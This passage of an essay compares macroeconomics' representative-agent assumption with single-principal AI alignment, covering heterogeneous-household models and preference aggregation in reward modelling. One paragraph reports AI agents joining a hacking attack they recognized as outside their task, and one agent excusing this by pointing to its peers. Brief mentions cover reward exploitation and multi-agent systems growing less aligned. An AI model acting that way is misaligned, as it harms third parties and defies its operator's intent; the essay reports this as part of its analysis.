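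Critch and Krueger cite some historical grounds for optimism. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer within 14 years of learning about the damage, and engineers have run the internet's basic protocols by rough consensus. As a counterexample, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted and caused a sudden collapse in share prices. They don't predict which precedent AI will follow, but think it wise to work on multi/multi problems before the need is urgent.

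A deeper objection is that the institutions themselves may stop serving ordinary people. Gradual disempowerment is the idea that humans could lose influence little by little, without any single AI system seizing power, as AI takes over the work that makes economies and governments depend on people. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks that giving everyone a faithful AI representative would help a little but not enough to prevent this.

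Kulveit argues that companies and states also pursue goals and will have their own AI systems. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are human, and a clever opponent can sometimes beat them. In future, the person's cheap AI model may face one running on vastly more computing power. Companies also have trouble acting as one because their thinking is spread across many employees, who lose information and get in each other's way. AI could remove much of that handicap. A company's AI systems can share all their information and follow one plan, while millions of personal assistants with different owners would still face the problem of the ten.

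Market prices might not keep an economy working for people either. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for humans or more copies of itself. If buyers can't perfectly tell normal machines from ones that copy themselves faster, the fast copiers take over and human consumption falls to zero, even though markets are competitive. The result depends on that assumption about buyers.

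Kulveit's remedy is something like a state devoted to empowering its citizens, so he agrees that law and institutions are part of the answer. He doubts that aligning each assistant with its owner will be enough to produce such a state. He predicts that weaker representatives will lose to stronger ones, but calls this a bet. His research group tried to test the prediction by having AI systems of different strengths negotiate, but cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of funding.

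## What the assumption cost macroeconomics

Theorems and invented examples show that a representative agent can mislead economists, but not how badly it has misled them. Economists can now measure some of the damage because they have rebuilt many standard models with households that differ. On some questions, the old and new models give the same answer. On others, the representative-agent models were badly wrong or reached the right answer for the wrong reason.

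### What people do with a lottery prize

The assumption fails most clearly on the marginal propensity to consume, the share of extra income that a household spends within a given period. The representative household in a standard model lives forever and can save and borrow freely, so it spreads a windfall over all its future years. At an interest rate of 5 percent, it would spend 5 percent of the windfall each year and never touch the principal.

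Norwegian lottery winners behave quite differently. Auclert, Rognlie and Straub (2026), in *Understanding the Macroeconomic Implications of Heterogeneity*, compare the share of a prize that winners spent each year with the predictions of three models. The approximate figures are:

| | Year of the win | One year later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian winners | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
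| Representative agent | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Two agents | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Many differing households | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

A two-agent model divides people into spenders, who spend all their income immediately, and savers, who behave like the representative household. If 47 percent of people are spenders, the group spends about 0.50 of the prize in the first year (0.47 + 0.53 × 0.05). The spenders then have nothing left, so spending falls to about 0.03 of the prize the next year. Changing the share of spenders can't raise second-year spending much, because savers spend the prize very slowly.

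Households spend other windfalls quickly too. In *Implications of Fiscal-Monetary Interaction from HANK Models*, Kaplan (2025) reports that studies of government stimulus payments and other changes in income routinely find that households spend 20 to 40 percent of the money within one quarter.

### How a heterogeneous-agent model works

Auclert, Rognlie and Straub (2025), in *Fiscal and Monetary Policy with Heterogeneous Agents*, review the field using one fairly simple model. All its households start with the same prospects, but their earnings then rise and fall at random. They can't insure themselves against bad luck, and they can't borrow. Each quarter, a household divides what it has between spending and saving:

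spending + new savings = old savings with interest + after-tax earnings

A household's savings can't fall below zero, and this limit explains much of the difference between its behavior and the representative agent's. Suppose a household earns 50 this year and 150 next year, earns no interest, and would like to spend the same amount in both years. If it has no savings, it can spend only 50 now. If it receives 10 more, it will spend all 10 now, because 60 is still far below the 105 a year it would like to spend. A household with the same earnings and 100 in savings can already spend 150 in each year, so it will spend 5 of the extra 10 now and save the rest.

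Uninsurable risk explains why people spend lottery winnings gradually. A household that might lose its income keeps some savings as a cushion. A prize makes those savings larger than they need to be, so the household spends the excess over the next few years, faster than someone who planned to live off the interest forever.

Years of good and bad luck leave some households rich and others with nothing. Total spending therefore depends on who holds the wealth, so the modeller must track the whole distribution. Auclert and colleagues also let each household's patience change at random, about once in a generation. This helps the model match the total wealth of the United States (which they put at five times annual output) and the average marginal propensity to consume. The model fits the American wealth distribution closely, though it has too few people in the middle and too little inequality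 at the very top.

Many researchers instead model households as having both liquid savings, such as a bank balance, and illiquid savings, such as a house, which are costly to turn into cash. The model that fits the Norwegian data has this feature. A homeowner with an empty bank account may spend a windfall as quickly as a poor tenant would. Kaplan reports that between a quarter and a half of households have almost no liquid wealth, and that most of these have substantial illiquid wealth.

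To study recessions and policy, economists combine these households with the New Keynesian assumption that wages or prices adjust slowly, so that output depends on how much people want to spend. The result is a HANK (heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian) model. The version with one household is called RANK.

The simple HANK model still uses a representative agent for wages, which its unions set to suit an imaginary worker with average consumption. Auclert and colleagues note that if the unions maximized workers' average welfare instead, inequality would also affect wages and inflation.

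### Taxes now or taxes later

Suppose the government buys 100 more of goods and raises taxes by 100 at the same time, while the central bank holds the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) steady. Auclert and colleagues show that output rises by exactly 100 in all three types of model. The reason is visible in the equation that links output to spending:

change in output = M × (change in output − change in taxes) + change in government purchases

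M describes how much households spend, in each period, out of changes in their after-tax income. If output and taxes both rise by 100, after-tax income stays the same, so M doesn't affect the result, whether households would spend 5 percent of any extra income or half of it. This holds only if the taxes fall on the same people who earn the extra income, so a tax aimed at the rich or the poor would change the result.

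The models give different results when the government cuts taxes now, borrows to cover the cut, and raises taxes later to repay the debt. The representative household knows it will owe the money later and saves the whole tax cut, so output doesn't change. Economists call this Ricardian equivalence.

In a two-agent model, the spenders spend their tax cut. If they make up a fifth of the population, a tax cut of 1 percent of output first raises spending by 0.2 percent of output. That spending becomes income for everybody, and the spenders spend their fifth of it too, and so on until output has risen by 0.25 percent. When the government later raises taxes by 1 percent of output, output falls by 0.25 percent.

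With many differing households, the boost is larger at first and lasts for years, even after taxes start to rise. Households save part of the tax cut and spend it later. They also expect their incomes to stay high for a while, so they spend some of that money in advance. The savings gradually move up the wealth distribution, which Auclert and colleagues call "trickling up". Poorer households spend their savings fastest, and this adds to the incomes of people who spend more slowly. The boost fades only when most of the money has reached people who spend hardly any of it. A central bank that raises interest rates when inflation rises will weaken the boost but not remove it.

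A representative agent also rules out some situations altogether. Kaplan gives the example of a government whose spending, excluding interest, permanently exceeds its tax revenue by 2.2 percent of output. This is possible if government debt is 88 percent of output, the nominal interest rate is 1.9 percent, inflation is 2 percent and the economy grows by 2.4 percent a year in real terms. The real interest rate is then −0.1 percent, which is 2.5 percentage points below the growth rate, so the government can run a deficit before interest of 2.5 percent of its debt, or 2.2 percent of output, every year without the debt outgrowing the economy.

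Households that need a cushion may accept a return below the economy's growth rate because government debt is safe. A representative household needs no cushion, and in the standard model the interest rate can't stay below the growth rate. Yet Kaplan says the United States has arguably been running persistent deficits of this kind since the early 2000s. He also says that much of the profession overlooked earlier research on how government budgets and monetary policy interact, partly because the version of RANK that became standard made the government's budget unimportant.

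### The right total by the wrong route

A cut in interest rates can raise spending in two ways. The direct effect is that saving becomes less attractive, so people spend more now. The indirect effect is that this extra spending creates jobs and income, and people spend that income too.

Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2018), in *Monetary Policy According to HANK*, found that nearly all of consumption's response to an interest rate cut is direct in a representative-agent (RANK) model. In their heterogeneous-agent (HANK) model, the direct effect is always small and most of the response comes from higher incomes. Households with no liquid savings don't react to small changes in interest rates, and those who fear running out of savings don't plan far enough ahead to react much. Wealthy households lose interest income when rates fall, which partly offsets their reason to spend more. They cite earlier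 studies of national data in which consumption responded little to interest rates after controlling for income.

One might expect the two models to disagree about the total effect as well, but they need not. Suppose 40 percent of people are spenders, and a rate cut leads savers to consume 1 percent more. Spenders ignore interest rates and consume whatever they earn. If everyone's income rises in line with output, the percentage rise in output, Y, must satisfy

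Y = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × Y

so Y = 1. The answer would be 1 for any other share of spenders below 100 percent, including zero, which is the representative-agent case. More spenders mean a smaller direct effect, but also a larger indirect effect that exactly makes up for it.

Auclert and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in their full model if the government has no debt. When government debt equals a year's output, HANK gives a slightly larger response than RANK, because a rate cut reduces the government's interest payments and lets it lower taxes.

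A central banker who only wanted to know the total effect of a rate cut could therefore have done well with RANK. But RANK can give the wrong answer when something changes along the route from the rate cut to output, which is Kirman's second charge. In RANK, it makes no difference when the government passes on its interest savings, whereas in Auclert and colleagues' model, a rate cut raises output less if the government is slow to lower taxes. Cutting rates by 2 points for one quarter also has the same effect in RANK as cutting them by 1 point for two quarters. In Kaplan and colleagues' model, the larger, shorter cut can do more because the government saves on interest sooner.

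Some failures of the old models had a different cause, so replacing the representative agent wouldn't have been enough to fix them. Actual spending responds to interest rates after a delay, but spending in the simplest HANK models responds immediately. Auclert and colleagues had to assume that households are slow to update their expectations about the economy before their model matched both the quick spending of windfalls and the slow response to interest rates.

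### Krusell and Smith's shortcut

The best-known defence of the representative agent comes from Per Krusell and Tony Smith, who had built an alternative to it. In 1998 they studied an economy in which households risk unemployment and save by owning capital, such as machines and buildings. *Inequality, Heterogeneity, and Consumption in the Journal of Political Economy* (Kaplan 2017) explains the difficulty they faced. To decide how much to save, a household has to forecast interest rates. These depend on how much capital there will be, which depends on how much everyone else saves, and therefore on the entire distribution of wealth.

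Krusell and Smith let households make their forecasts from average wealth alone, and the forecasts were extremely accurate. They called this finding approximate aggregation. Except among very poor households, saving rises with wealth in an almost straight line, which nearly meets Gorman's condition of parallel straight lines. Very poor households own so little capital that their saving barely affects the total.

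The economy's output, consumption and investment also moved almost exactly as they would have with a single household. Kaplan stresses that this was a separate finding, because average wealth can be enough to forecast an economy that still behaves quite differently from one with a representative agent. When Krusell and Smith adjusted their model to better fit the actual distribution of wealth, consumption and income moved together very differently than in the representative-agent model, since households that own little capital can still do much of the spending.

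According to Economics Observatory's *How are economic models adapting to rising inequality and the pandemic*, most households in these early models reacted to a recession in much the same way, despite their different incomes. Inequality therefore had little chance to affect the models' results. Even so, for years most macroeconomists took Krusell and Smith's work as evidence that differences between households were not an important cause of booms and recessions.

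### Do distributions improve forecasts?

The economist John Cochrane thinks that this older view may still be roughly right. In a blog post, *New York Times on HANK, and questions*, Cochrane (2023) first objects that critics overlook the complete-markets representative, which doesn't require people to be identical. He accepts that real markets aren't complete, but asks how much this matters. He describes macroeconomics as the search for a function:

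next year's totals = function of (this year's totals, policy) + unpredictable shocks

HANK models are useful for this purpose only if adding facts about distribution, such as how consumption varies between people, improves the function. Cochrane's impression was that it does "not much", though he invited researchers to prove him wrong.

Some later evidence supports him. Chang, Chen and Schorfheide (2024), in *Heterogeneity and Aggregate Fluctuations*, estimated how the distribution of earnings and economic aggregates affect each other, and found generally small effects. Acharya, Chen and colleagues, in *Estimating HANK for Central Banks*, found that a prominent HANK model was notably worse at forecasting real economic activity than a widely used representative-agent model. They call the HANK model's results for consumption disappointing, since the two models differ mainly in how they treat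 households.

These failures are real, but a model can forecast well and still be unsafe to use for policy. Lucas argued this in the 1970s, and Chang, Kim and Schorfheide showed it for the representative agent using a simulated economy. The distribution of earnings may also be the wrong one to look at, because a household's spending depends so much on its liquid savings.

Matthew Rognlie, one of the economists behind the lottery comparison, replied to Cochrane in the comments. He pointed out that his team had predicted in 2018 that government deficits would raise spending for a long time, and argued that the years after the large deficits of 2020 and 2021 bore this out. The prediction deserves some credit, but the pandemic was a poor test of it because many other things were affecting spending and inflation at once. Rognlie also argued that economists need to know who owes and owns what to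 explain why spending rises when people can borrow against their homes and falls when lenders become stricter.

Cochrane grants that economists may want to know whom a recession hurts, but considers that a separate question from what moves the totals. But whom it hurts can affect how seriously governments should take recessions. Lucas calculated in 1987 that booms and recessions do little harm to a representative household, since total income doesn't vary much. Two years later Ayşe İmrohoroğlu allowed for unemployment and limits on borrowing, and found that the harm could be four or five times as large. That may still be small, but averaging households into one representative agent had hidden most of it.

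### When interest rates can't fall

*Imperfect Risk Sharing and the Business Cycle* (Berger, Bocola and Dovis, 2023) measures how much the lack of insurance contributes to recessions. If people could insure against everything, each household's share of total consumption would stay the same. In reality these shares change, and people who know this save more as a precaution. The paper shows that a representative agent can reproduce the economy's totals if its patience changes in the right way.

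Suppose two people each consume half of the total this year. Next year one will consume 60 percent and the other 40 percent, but neither knows which. Dividing each old share by the new one and averaging gives

(50/60 + 50/40)/2 = 1.04

The representative must therefore give next year about 4 percent more weight than either person does. With full insurance, it would always give next year the same weight as they do.

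Using American spending surveys from 1992 to 2017, Berger and colleagues calculated this adjustment from households that were probably able to save as much as they wanted. They made a similar adjustment for labour supply, then found that output would have varied only about 7 percent less with full insurance. When worried households cut their spending, the central bank can usually lower interest rates enough to offset most of the effect.

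During the Great Recession, interest rates reached zero and the central bank couldn't cut them further. Output fell by 6.6 percent between 2007 and 2009. Berger and colleagues estimate that it would have fallen by 3.9 percent with full insurance, so imperfect insurance accounts for about two fifths of the fall. The introduction to their paper attributes one third of the recession's output losses to imperfect insurance. The lowest figure, about a quarter for 2007 to 2009, comes from Dovis's comment on Cochrane's post and is still much larger than 7 percent.

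Debortoli and Galí found the same dependence on the central bank in theoretical models. Their representative-agent, two-agent and HANK models behave much more alike when the central bank responds to inflation than when it holds the real interest rate fixed. If the bank keeps inflation exactly on target, differences between households have no effect on total output. The representative-agent assumption therefore did the most harm when the central bank could no longer offset shortfalls in spending.

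Berger and colleagues' method keeps the representative agent and corrects it with data about individuals. This works for explaining the past, but they warn that economists can't use it to evaluate policies, because the correction would change with the policy. They also warn that it can't be used to judge welfare.

### Why the replacement took so long

More than seventy years separate Gorman's theorem from the use of HANK models in central banks:

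| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1953 | Gorman shows how alike people must be for one household to represent them |
| 1986–1994 | Truman Bewley, İmrohoroğlu, Mark Huggett and Rao Aiyagari model households with uninsurable risk |
| 1989 | John Campbell and Gregory Mankiw propose a model of spenders and savers |
| 1998 | Krusell and Smith add economy-wide shocks to a model with uninsurable risk |
| 2003–2008 | Books by Michael Woodford and Jordi Galí help make RANK the standard model for policy |
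| 2007–2008 | Researchers put spenders and savers into New Keynesian models |
| 2012–2018 | Researchers develop HANK models |
| 2026 | Several leading central banks have models based on Auclert and colleagues' framework |

Policy work came to rely more on the representative agent after economists had built alternatives. In *Heterogeneous agent macroeconomics has a long history, and it raises many questions* (2018), the historian of economics Béatrice Cherrier says she thinks the usual story that these alternatives were discovered late is wrong. While studying economists at the University of Minnesota, she realized that heterogeneous-agent models were "already all over the place" by the mid-1980s. Saïdi and colleagues add that separate communities in the United States and Europe developed these models for different reasons.

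Computing power was an obstacle for the most detailed models. Describing a distribution of wealth exactly can take infinitely many numbers, and Krusell and Smith needed their shortcut to handle it at all. Much faster methods arrived only in the last decade or so. In 2020, Moll wrote in *Research Agenda* that HANK models seemed to have influenced the Federal Reserve's new policy framework, but that economists needed more experience with them before using them day to day. He and Kaplan had started a four-day course for central bankers in 2019.

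But computing can't be the whole explanation. Backhouse and Cherrier point out that blaming computers assumes economists already knew what they wanted to do and lacked only the machines. A model with two agents hardly needs a computer, and it is enough to break Ricardian equivalence and give a high marginal propensity to consume. Yet almost twenty years passed between Campbell and Mankiw's version and its use in New Keynesian models.

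Better data also helped, since economists now have large datasets that follow individual households, but some of the important evidence was old. In 1989 Stephen Zeldes used an American survey to show that the spending of households with little wealth depended on their current income, as it should if they couldn't borrow. Its spending data covered only food, though, and in 1995 Orazio Attanasio and Guglielmo Weber showed that tests like his were fragile, because changes in family size or in how much family members worked could produce similar results without any limit on borrowing. An economist in the late 1990s could reasonably have doubted that borrowing limits mattered much.

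Debortoli and Galí say that macroeconomists ignored inequality for decades because most of them thought it largely irrelevant to economic aggregates, and because the representative household was convenient. That belief rested partly on evidence, since Krusell and Smith's results seemed to support it, and partly on habit, since few economists checked whether those results would hold in models with realistic household spending. Phenomenal World (2020) links the revival of heterogeneous-agent models largely to the Great Recession, which affected households very differently, and to growing academic interest in inequality.

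The replacement is still incomplete. With a representative agent, economists can use the household's own preferences to work out the best policy response to a shock. Auclert and colleagues say that finding the best response in a realistic HANK model remains very difficult. Some researchers instead give the model's central bank the goal of keeping inflation and output close to their targets, which avoids choosing welfare weights.

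## How far the comparison carries over to AI

Alignment researchers have borrowed a lot from economics, mostly from contract theory and voting theory. No published work appears to apply Kirman's critique of the representative agent to alignment point by point. The parallels drawn so far between economies and reward models are therefore mostly inferences, although the results in each field do not depend on them.

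### Partial comparisons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come closest to a full comparison, since they criticize both targeting one person's preferences and aggregating everyone's. But their argument against aggregation draws on the history of central planning. Austrian economists argued that no planner could gather and process enough information to run an economy. An AI system that maximized humanity's aggregate preferences would face the same problem, and would also have to infer those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that no developer has an incentive to build an impartial system, because developers need investors and answer to governments. Both objections would apply even if humanity had a perfect representative.

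*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses the principal–agent problem to identify three sources of misalignment. The system's formal objective may differ from what people want, people may be unable to see what the system is doing, and the people involved may want different things. Kirman's critique concerns only the third source. A chatbot with a badly written objective would still be misaligned if all its users were identical, so the precedent covers only part of the alignment problem.

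Hadfield and Koh compare a reward function to a contract, which can never cover every situation. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a whole economy with misaligned AI agents. Firm owners delegate AI capacity to an agent that diverts some of it to an unauthorized task. Useful AI services then become scarcer, so each extra unit adds more to profit. An agent that cares partly about the firm's revenue therefore has a reason to divert less. Edelman and Zhi-Xuan, in *Better AI and Institutions via Thick Models of Choice*, object that economics leaves out people's shared values and norms. Kirman's objection was different, since he was willing to assume that individuals behave as economics textbooks describe.

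The central parallel, stated in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), is that a chatbot trained on the pooled judgments of an unrepresentative group of contractors optimizes "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". The worry is also common outside academic work. The forum post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) argues that a system can hardly be aligned with humans in general when humans aren't aligned with each other. Its author thought it at least 70 percent likely that somebody had already considered the question exhaustively.

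### Society as the operator

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it pursues society's goals and takes account of everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it increases political polarization. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he doesn't mind and leaves the same system running, with the same effects, direct alignment has succeeded and social alignment has failed.

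Korinek and Balwit then describe "ideal social alignment", which assumes that society has a complete ranking of all the choices the system might face, and that society itself builds and controls the system. Social alignment then reduces to direct alignment, with society as the operator. This is in effect a normative representative, and Korinek and Balwit treat it as a benchmark that nobody can reach in practice. They also consider an altruistic operator who carries out society's wishes, and warn that the operator becomes a dictator once their idea of those wishes is wrong or out of date.

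They propose that AI systems follow only the rankings on which people agree. If everyone prefers A to B and to C but people disagree about B and C, a socially aligned system must choose A when A is available, and may choose either B or C when it isn't. Agreement becomes rarer as groups grow. If each person independently has a 95 percent chance of preferring A to B, the chance that everyone prefers A is 77 percent in a group of five but less than 1 percent in a group of a hundred.

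Korinek and Balwit therefore suggest that near-universal agreement could be enough. This helps, but it can bring back Condorcet cycles. A cycle of 90 percent majorities needs at least ten options, by the same reasoning that limits a three-step cycle to two-thirds majorities. A society choosing between a few policies therefore cannot have such a cycle. A chatbot can produce far more than ten responses to a prompt, so a cycle is possible there, though it would require a very peculiar pattern of disagreement.

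### Do groups turn into agents?

Some alignment researchers came to the representative agent by asking whether a system made of many parts will behave like one agent, using financial markets as a test case. John Wentworth argued that a market doesn't. Nobody can drain money from an efficient market through a cycle of trades, but the trades it accepts depend on how wealth is divided among the traders, so it has no utility function of its own.

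Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disputes this in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Suppose a market consists of Alice and Bob, and each can veto a trade. One offer takes 1 pepper from Alice and gives Bob 2 mushrooms. Another gives Alice 3 peppers and takes 2 mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second, because each would lose something. If they accepted both, Alice would gain 2 peppers overall and Bob would have what he started with. She could then give him a pepper, leaving each of them 1 pepper better off. Soares expects traders who are clever enough and want resources to find some way of doing this.

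Wentworth changed his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?* sets out the argument that persuaded him. John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a swap:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Suppose half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. John vetoes the anchovy and David vetoes the pepperoni, so they keep what they have, which is worth an average of 1.5 to John and 2 to David. If they sign a contract beforehand to give up both vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which is worth an average of 2 to John and 2.5 to David. The pair then behaves like one person who ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If the offers come in other proportions, they can give up each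 veto with a suitable probability.

The essay challenges economists with the question "If there's no representative agent, then why ain't you rich yet?" Its argument is that whenever a group fails to act as one agent, there should be a contract that benefits everyone, and somebody could charge a fee for arranging it.

This closely resembles the complete-markets defence of the representative agent, and the evidence on household spending is a good answer to it. Many people can't insure themselves against losing their income, even though such insurance would be worth a lot to them. One obstacle is moral hazard, because an insurer can't easily see whether someone is trying to find work. The essay lists weak points in its own argument. The argument requires John and David to expect the same mix of offers, and they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. A commenter on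 Soares's dialogue adds that side deals between distant parties must pass through many intermediaries, and compares this to a villager in medieval France trying to send $10 to a villager in China.

Another commenter lists Jackson and Yariv's paper on representative agents as relevant reading. Their theorem doesn't settle the debate, because it doesn't show whether the market has a utility function of a different form from the traders'.

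Soares's argument may work better for AI systems than for people. AI agents that can read each other's code could make binding agreements that people can't, so a group of them might act as one agent while their owners remained divided. That agent would still not be a normative representative of the owners, because its preferences would depend on who had more bargaining power when the agents made their agreement.

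### Choosing a target

A target for an AI system, unlike an economist's description of a population, need not match what people choose. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories, but a developer could still reasonably give copyright holders a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard people's answers as information about what matters. The best way to use it might be a veto, an average, or extra weight for the people most exposed to a harm, who often know most about it.

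They also point out that annotators mostly don't report what they want for themselves. Developers ask them to judge how well a response follows instructions, or whether it is harmful, and these judgments can be mistaken. This important difference from shopping makes a single principal easier to defend. Liu and colleagues illustrate RLHF with a question about who is president of South Africa. One chatbot answered Jacob Zuma, who had left office, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa. If annotators disagree about which answer is better, some of them are wrong.

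Pooling judgments is a good way to reduce mistakes. Suppose each annotator has a 70 percent chance of recognizing the better answer, independently of the others. A majority of 5 annotators will be right 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 25 will be right 98 percent of the time. But if 70 percent of people like short answers and 30 percent like long ones, asking 25 people instead of 5 only gives a more precise estimate of the split.

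Many questions fall between these cases. Whether a joke is demeaning is partly a question of fact about how it affects people, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that most annotators may be insensitive to some kinds of discrimination. Those annotators would then err in the same direction, and adding more annotators would make the wrong answer look more certain.

A developer who has chosen a target also eventually needs a description of people. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) compares voting with reward modelling. An election typically has to pick a winner from a list of candidates, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged. A developer might have good reasons for choosing "what these annotators would approve of" as a target and still get a bad chatbot because the reward model predicts their approval badly.

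### One model for everyone

Developers train a chatbot on an overall objective, whereas an economy has none. This difference doesn't by itself make a single principal a more accurate idea in alignment than in economics, because the people a chatbot serves can still have different preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that when people have different reward functions, the only kind of shared reward that gives a well-defined problem is an affine combination of theirs, which is a weighted sum plus a constant, so developers who train a single system still have to choose welfare weights.

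In one way, the single principal is riskier than the representative agent. Ann and Bob can ignore an economist who describes them as one household, and go on eating as they like, but a chatbot trained on the average of what they want gives both of them the average. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) calls the result "preference mediocrity" and compares it to making shoes in only one size.

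Training may also fail to give an AI the single objective its designers intended. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reviews research on models that exploit flaws in their reward, or that remain competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. The representative agent doesn't have this problem, because economists can assume that it maximizes the utility function they give it.

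### Serving one person first

Researchers have good reason to start with one principal, because a system that can't follow anyone's intentions can't serve a group either. Korinek and Balwit divide direct alignment into three tasks: working out what the operator wants, conveying it to the system and getting the system to do it. Only the first task changes when society replaces the operator. In one of their examples, Ted builds a system to screen job applications and leaves race out of the training data to avoid bias. The system infers race from names, addresses and schools, and reproduces the bias. Ted wanted fair decisions as much as the applicants did, so a better way of combining their preferences wouldn't have helped.

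A more dramatic case is the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Großmann, an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that AI agents had identified the attack as outside their intended task but took part anyway. One agent wrote that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part. The attack harmed a third party, but the agents also failed to do what their operator intended, so research on aligning AI with a single principal could have helped prevent it.

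Being able to serve one person is necessary for serving many, but it may not bring researchers much closer to that goal. Großmann argues that success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. He cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues in which organizations made up of several AI agents became better at achieving their goals while becoming less aligned. The history of economics is also a reason not to assume that a field will move on from its simplest case soon enough. Policy work came to depend more on the representative agent after alternatives existed.

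People also agree about many of the things they ask AI systems to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score is reasonable in narrow settings such as buying groceries, planning a trip or checking maths homework, where people readily trade one consideration against another. Ali and colleagues' toxicity raters agreed with one another much less, as did the groups that ranked political statements.

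A single figure for agreement would hide such differences. Kierans and colleagues measure conflict separately for each subject, and multiply it by the geometric mean of how much the two people care:

conflict between two people = chance that their goals are incompatible × √(w1 × w2)

Suppose everyone in a large population wants correct arithmetic, but half want blunt answers and half want gentle ones. If everyone cares fully about both tone and arithmetic, so that every weight is 1, average conflict is 50 percent on tone and zero on arithmetic. Averaging the two gives 25 percent, which doesn't match the conflict on either subject. If the people who want gentle answers care very little about tone, with a weight of 0.04, conflict on tone falls to 10 percent, even though people are still evenly split. A chatbot that was blunt with everyone would then do little harm.

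### A model for each person

A chatbot usually talks to one person at a time, so a developer might avoid aggregation by adapting it to each user. Gârbacea argues that this would help people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. In support, she cites gains of 15 to 30 percent over ordinary models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized language tasks.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can recognize what a particular person wants. Each question came with a list of what the person asking cared about. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one response that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. Human raters scored the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the person's wishes and the second about 1.5. A reward model passed if it scored the response that followed the list higher, which would happen half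 the time by guessing.

| Reward model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (general) | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork 8B (general) | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Bradley–Terry, fine-tuned | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| VPL (personalized) | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL (personalized) | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

The general models had no information about the user, but the best of them outperformed every model designed for personalization. This was a hard test for the personalized models, because the data contained only one question per user and some of the methods are meant to learn from several. However, VPL beat the fine-tuned Bradley–Terry model by 6 to 10 points on lifestyle and society.

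Ma and colleagues present a best score of 76 percent as a failure of general models. It can also be read as partial support for a single principal, since the models often guessed what someone wanted without knowing who they were. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between individual and general preferences. Another reason may be that the responses differed in quality. Raters scored the ones that avoided the list about 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, so a model could sometimes pick correctly by choosing the response that was better for anyone. Gemini may also have had an advantage in judging responses it had written.

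Better personalization would not solve the problem of requests that affect other people. Korinek and Balwit give examples of systems that watch people, trick them into buying things, or discriminate unfairly between job and loan applicants. LaCroix adds predictive policing, where a system learns from biased arrest records and the communities it affects most have the least chance to correct it. In each case, adapting the system more closely to its operator could make things worse for everyone else, as with the ten faithful assistants.

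Gârbacea proposes letting models adapt to each user within shared safety limits. Somebody must then choose limits for everyone, which is a smaller aggregation problem than choosing every response. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour negotiated norms, which would include such limits. They suggest that a good assistant might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and might refuse to help if asked to do harm directly. They expect people to agree on rules like these more easily than on how to weigh everybody's preferences. They also think disagreement matters little when people can each run their own system without much effect on others. Großmann reasonably objects that a similar proposal by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. But people who disagree about values sometimes accept the same procedure,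 so the replacement may still be an improvement.

Developers can also rank people by priority instead of averaging their preferences. A chatbot might follow its developer's safety rules first, then the instructions of the business that deploys it, then those of the user. This resolves conflicts predictably, but it is close to dictatorship. As Korinek and Balwit summarize Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, letting one person dictate is the only general method that turns individual rankings into a rational social ranking. With a strict order of priority, the developer dictates, the business decides whatever the developer leaves open, and the user decides what remains. People outside the order, such as a job applicant whom the system rejects, have no influence unless someone in it writes a rule to protect them. Korinek and Balwit also note that some strict priorities of this kind cannot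 be represented by any utility function, so a reward model that gives each response one score may be unable to follow them exactly.

### When one principal should be good enough

These arguments suggest conditions under which a single principal should be a good approximation. The conditions are inferences from the economics and alignment research, and researchers could test them separately for each task.

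A useful first measurement is what people lose by sharing one response:

cost of sharing = average rating if everyone gets their own favourite − average rating if everyone gets the best single response

Suppose six people out of ten rate a direct answer 5 and a cautious one 3, and the other four do the reverse. Giving everyone the direct answer gets an average rating of 4.2, while giving each person their favourite gets 5, so the loss from giving everyone the same answer is 0.8. For a question with one right answer, the loss should be close to zero. Researchers would need two rounds of ratings, one to identify each person's favourite and another to score it, because otherwise random changes of mind would look like differences in taste. The measure also assumes that one point on the scale is worth the same to everyone, which researchers can't tell from the ratings.

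| One principal should work well if | Test | Evidence against it |
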